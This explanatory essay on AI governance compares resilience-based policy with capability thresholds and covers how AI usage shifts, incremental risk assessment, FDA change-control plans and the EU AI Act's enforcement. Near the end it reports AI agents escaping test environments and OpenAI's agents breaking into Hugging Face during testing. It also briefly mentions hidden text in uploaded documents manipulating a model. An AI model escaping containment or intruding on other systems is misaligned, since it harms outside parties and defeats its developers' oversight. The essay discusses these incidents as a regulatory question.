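In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor recommend an approach that relies less on measuring what a model can do. They want governments to build resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Their proposals include building technical expertise in government, protecting whistleblowers, requiring companies to report incidents, and helping defenders use AI. They prefer policies that will still be useful, or at least do little damage, if policymakers turn out to be wrong about the future of AI.

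They would also object to putting a probability on an AI catastrophe and comparing it with the cost of a safeguard. There is no record of similar events from which to estimate the probability, and people disagree about how to value the possible outcomes. The 1.7% calculation partly avoids the first problem, because it requires only a judgement about whether the probability is above or below 1.7%. But if credible estimates range from 0.001% to 20%, the calculation can't settle whether the safeguard is worth its cost.

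Resilience can be worthwhile even if AI adds no danger. Suppose that a better system for detecting outbreaks costs 10 units and removes 20% of the harm from any pandemic. If there is a 6% chance of a natural pandemic that would do 1,000 units of harm, the system prevents 12 units on average, which is more than it costs. If AI adds a 5% chance of an equally severe attack, the system prevents 22 units. A safeguard on the AI model that removes 60% of the harm from such attacks would prevent 30 units, but it would do nothing about natural pandemics. A government could support both, because the detection system would still prevent 16 units with the safeguard in place.

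Resilience also depends on assumptions about capability. People must have time to respond, and the damage must be small enough for them to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through society gradually, which would give institutions time to adapt. If a single failure could be irreparable, preparing to recover would not be enough. A threshold can address such a danger only if somebody names the ability behind it in advance, detects that ability in time and can still control who uses the model.

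The two approaches conflict over access. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, partly because this creates single points of failure and leaves fewer people able to work on defences. OpenAI's plan for Astra is a compromise that gives defenders the advanced abilities before the general public. This head start is useful only if defenders can fix flaws before attackers get a comparable model. A browser company may release a fix within days, but a hospital may keep using a scanner with old software for years.

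## Can assessment and law keep up as applications change?

A risk assessment covers a system as it was when assessed, but people keep finding new uses for it afterwards. The argument from uncertain capability depends on people finding these uses too quickly for anyone to follow. OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish figures on what people ask their models to do, so researchers can at least roughly check whether this is true.

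### How quickly uses change

For the largest study, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, had a language model sort about 1.1 million conversations by topic, so that no researcher had to read them. Each topic's share of messages changed as follows:

| Topic | July 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
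| Technical help | 12% | about 5% |
| Images and other media | 2% | just over 7% |
| Everything else | about 7% | about 11% |

The gains add up to about 19% of the total, which is how much moved from one topic to another in a year. But people sent more than five times as many messages in July 2025 as in July 2024, so no topic in the table received fewer messages. Even technical help roughly doubled. A 2024 assessment of how ChatGPT handles writing would have covered over three times as many messages a year later, although writing's share had fallen by a third.

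Between June 2024 and June 2025, messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% of the total, mainly because existing users changed their habits. The work-related share kept falling until December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026). OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) calls images and other media the fastest-growing use, but their share of messages in the second quarter of 2026 was 7.8%, less than a percentage point higher than in July 2025.

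Anthropic's figures cover shorter periods. The March edition of its Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) compared conversations from February 2026 with a sample from the previous November. On its chat service, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, partly because some students were on holiday, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Almost all the work tasks had appeared in earlier samples. However, among companies that connect their own software to Claude, two kinds of automated work at least doubled their share in three months. One was finding and contacting sales prospects, and the other was monitoring markets and proposing investments.

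For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day. Personal use rose from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, so the mix changed about twice as much between Friday and Saturday as between November and February. The weekend change doesn't require a new assessment, because the weekday uses return on Monday.

How much people delegate to AI may matter more than what they ask it to do. When people write a blog post or article with Anthropic's chat products, the median conversation has 13 rounds of exchange. In Claude Code, an agent that works more independently, the median session that produces a blog post has only one human prompt, so a person has far fewer chances to catch a mistake even though the application is the same.

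The broad mix of applications changes gradually, and most tasks are familiar, but a particular use can double within months, so the premise that applications change quickly is partly right. A dangerous change can also go unnoticed within a broad topic. For example, "Practical guidance" includes both workout plans and health advice. If questions about medicines had risen from 0.1% to 1% of all messages, while requests for workout plans had fallen by the same amount, the table would look the same.

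Company data also leave out much of what a safety assessor would want to know. The ChatGPT study excludes business and education accounts, people who said they were under 18, users who opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, deleted conversations and banned accounts. Excluding banned accounts probably removes some of the worst misuse. OpenAI's more recent *Signals individual data* (2026) also leaves out Codex, its programming agent, so it probably understates business and technical use. Rare uses are also easy to miss in percentages. People sent ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so a use found in one message in 100,000 would have occurred about 26,000 times a day.

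### Assessing only what has changed

An assessor doesn't have to start again after every change. In *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025), Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues at IBM propose attaching each risk to one part of the system, such as the model, the use, the context or the prompt. A company that puts the same model to a new use must identify the risks of that use and its context, but it already knows the risks of the model. Piorkowski and colleagues still think the use determines which of the model's risks matter.

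Suppose a recruitment firm has a model summarise job interviews. It could decide in advance which changes require a new assessment and how much of the old one it can keep:

| Change | What the firm can keep | What it must assess |
|---|---|---|
| The model also ranks the candidates | Tests of how often it invents facts | Whether the rankings are unfair to some groups |
| The firm sends summaries to outside employers | Tests of the summaries' accuracy | Privacy, and whether employers can spot mistakes |
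| Candidates can upload their own documents | Tests on interviews | Whether hidden text in a document can manipulate the model |
| The developer replaces the model | The list of uses and of the people affected | How well the new model does each task |

This works only if somebody notices the change. The firm will know when it adds a feature, but may not know when its staff start using the model for something else. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that, six months after signing up, people had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first 28 days. If the firm's staff behaved similarly, an assessment based on their first month would miss half the kinds of task they had tried by the end of six months.

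The firm can look for new uses by regularly checking a sample of requests. Suppose staff begin to ask the model about employment law, and these questions start at 0.1% of requests and grow by half every month. After a year, they would make up 13% of requests. After three months, the share would be only about 0.34%, but a random sample of 1,000 requests would have a 97% chance of including at least one such question. A quarterly check would therefore probably find the new use while it was still small.

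Sampling is much less useful for detecting rare but severe misuse. A sample of 1,000 requests would almost certainly miss misuse that occurs once in a million, so a developer also needs automatic filters and a way for people to report incidents.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. Congress wrote this power into law in December 2022. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. The plan describes the changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

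In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA used the example of software that monitors intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when one becomes unstable. Suppose the first version detects 90% of these episodes but sounds 40 false alarms a day, so nurses have started to ignore the alarms. The plan allows the manufacturer to reduce false alarms by retraining the software on new patient data. Each new version must still detect at least 90% of episodes overall, and at least 85% among patients over 80, when tested on records the manufacturer has never used for training.

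The first retrained version gives only 20 false alarms a day and detects 91% of episodes, but only 78% among patients over 80, so the manufacturer can't release it. The next version gives 28 false alarms a day and detects 91% of episodes overall and 87% among those over 80. The manufacturer releases it, tells hospitals what has changed and monitors how well it works on the wards. If the manufacturer later wants to sell the software for use at home, it must go back to the FDA, because the plan doesn't cover that use.

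The plan should also specify how large the test must be. If the records contained only 50 episodes among patients over 80, a measured detection rate of 87% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and the true rate could easily be below 85%.

An open-ended chatbot fits such a plan less well than the monitor, whose purpose stays the same when its software changes. Users can give a chatbot a new purpose, such as answering questions about chest pain, without the developer modifying anything. The developer would also struggle to set a single pass mark for requests as different as a poem and a tax return.

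A plan could still cover some of a chatbot's behaviour. For example, the developer could promise that when users describe a heart attack, every new version will tell at least 99% of them to call an ambulance. This would help control only the dangers that the developer had already identified.

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. A change that the provider specified in its original assessment doesn't count as a "substantial modification", so it doesn't require a new assessment.

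### From intended purpose to general-purpose models

European product law usually starts from the purpose a manufacturer intends for its product. For example, a company that sells a toy for three-year-olds has to make it safe for them. The European Commission followed this approach in its first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021. The draft banned a few practices and placed strict duties on systems intended for listed high-risk purposes, such as selecting job applicants or marking exams.

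A general-purpose model had no intended purpose, so the draft placed no specific duties on its developer. If a large company sold access to such a model and a five-person firm turned it into a recruitment tool, the small firm would have had to document how the tool worked and what data had gone into it, although only the large company had much of that information. Lawmakers were still negotiating when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by then they could hardly ignore the gap.

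The final Act, adopted in 2024, keeps the list of high-risk uses and adds duties for developers of general-purpose models that apply however customers use the models. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), developers must write technical documentation, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, including by simulating attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from hackers.

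A model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that this is the case if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Engineers often estimate this number as

6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. With 200 billion parameters, it is 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above it. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold.

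Duties can also pass to a different company when a use changes. If a company turns a general chatbot into a tool for a high-risk purpose, the Act treats that company as the provider of a high-risk system. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) warn in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that dividing responsibility can be difficult in practice. An investigator can remove a faulty brake from a car and examine it, but a court may not be able to separate companies' contributions as easily once one has retrained another's model and a third has built it into a product.

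An amending law postponed the start of the duties for the listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027. Manufacturers of regulated products that contain AI, such as lifts, have until August 2028. The EU can already enforce the duties it added for general-purpose models, but not most of those it originally planned for high-risk uses.

### The Code of Practice and the first questions

In July 2025, the EU published a Code of Practice that independent experts wrote to help developers comply with the Act. The Code is voluntary, and its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, but the last applies only to models with systemic risk.

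Developers that follow the safety chapter must consider at least four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, test the model, usually bring in independent evaluators, and report to the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. These steps resemble companies' own policies on capability thresholds, but the AI Office can ask to see the evidence.

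The Code also requires a developer to update its report if something seriously weakens the case that the risk is acceptable, such as new tools, more computing power for each answer, or a major change in how people use the model. The developer must generally update the report on its most capable models at least every six months. If a use doubled its share of traffic every three months, that share would quadruple between updates, so the developer can't rely on scheduled updates alone.

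The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

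On 29 August, the Commission used its investigatory powers for the first time and sent two sets of binding questions, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set went to developers, including some of the most advanced, and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data.

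In early November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from test environments, asking how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told ECO (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026) that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she said the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

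The questions don't establish that either company broke the law, and Virkkunen described a formal investigation as a possible next step. By late November, civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

More than five years passed between the law's first draft and its first enforcement powers. Even so, its duty to report serious incidents is broad enough to cover agents that hack other companies, which hardly anyone was discussing in 2021. Monitoring has kept up less well than the law, so companies may miss incidents they would have to report.

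### Should the law regulate uses or models?

The dispute over whether safety is a property of a model or of its use affects what the law should regulate. Wang and colleagues think regulators should generally target uses and their consequences. A system that ranks job applicants and one that scores loan applications both raise concerns about discrimination, so a single law can cover them. A general-purpose model can write children's stories, draft contracts and produce computer code, and each use raises different concerns. Often these uses have only the model's technical properties in common, such as its size. Wang and colleagues argue that rules based on such properties tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

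Training compute is easy to measure but is a crude guide to harm. A compute threshold could miss a small model that spreads misinformation and include a large, harmless climate model. The EU's threshold applies only to general-purpose models, so it would exclude the climate model, but it could still miss the small one.

Companies can also avoid a technical rule by changing their methods. EU rules on genetically modified crops targeted one method of altering DNA, so seed producers turned to causing random mutations with chemicals and radiation, which may be just as risky. An AI developer could similarly keep its training run below a threshold of 10²⁵ operations and instead give the model more computing power for each answer.

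Wang and colleagues would accept technical thresholds as a last resort, on three conditions. Regulating how the technology is used must be impractical, the danger must be severe, plausible and due to the technology itself, and the rule's benefits must outweigh its harms. A pandemic that someone started with a model's help might meet the first two conditions, because punishing the culprit wouldn't undo the deaths. Unfair hiring wouldn't meet the first, because regulators can inspect employers.

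The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, supports duties based on capability. One argument for them is that a law regulating uses depends on people declaring their uses, which people planning an attack won't do. Capability is also a more direct measure of danger than compute, because a better scaffold can make a model more capable without extra training.

However, developers can estimate compute before training begins, but can test capability only once a model exists, and the tests may miss something. Regulators can use compute to decide which developers must run tests, and the test results to decide which precautions those developers must take. The EU's system is close to this.

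Rules for uses and duties on capable models prevent different harms:

| Harm | Rules for uses | Duties on capable models |
|---|---|---|
| An employer's recruitment tool ranks women lower | Can prevent it through checks on the tool | Likely to miss it, because the harm depends on how the employer uses the tool |
| A fraudster clones voices with a small model | Can punish it, if police find the fraudster | Likely to miss it, because the model is below the threshold |
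| A general chatbot gives a patient a fatal dose | May miss it, if nobody declares a medical use | May miss it, if the developer tests mainly for catastrophes |
| An attacker uses an advanced model to shut down a power grid | Can usually only punish it afterwards | Can help prevent it, if tests reveal the ability and safeguards work |
| An agent escapes while its developer is testing it | Likely to miss it, because nobody has put it on the market | Can help prevent it, if the duties begin before release |

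Both kinds of rule could fail to cover the fatal dose. But if a developer's own usage statistics show that millions of people ask its chatbot about medicines, a regulator could treat medical advice as one of the chatbot's purposes, even if the terms of service tell users to ask a doctor instead.

The escaped agent raises the question of when duties should begin. AI Impacts, a research group, argued in 2023 that product safety is a poor model for governing AI. Safety rules for goods such as toasters mainly cover the finished product, because a half-built toaster can do little harm outside the factory. An advanced AI system can do harm before its release, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

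Some legal experts think the AI Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission won't apply the rules during testing but will if a model escapes and affects the EU market. On this interpretation, enforcement begins only after containment has failed. The threat of a fine still gives developers a reason to build secure test environments, and those who sign the Code of Practice agree to start evaluating their models during development. Lawmakers could also require secure test environments directly, and could write that rule without knowing how people will eventually use the models.
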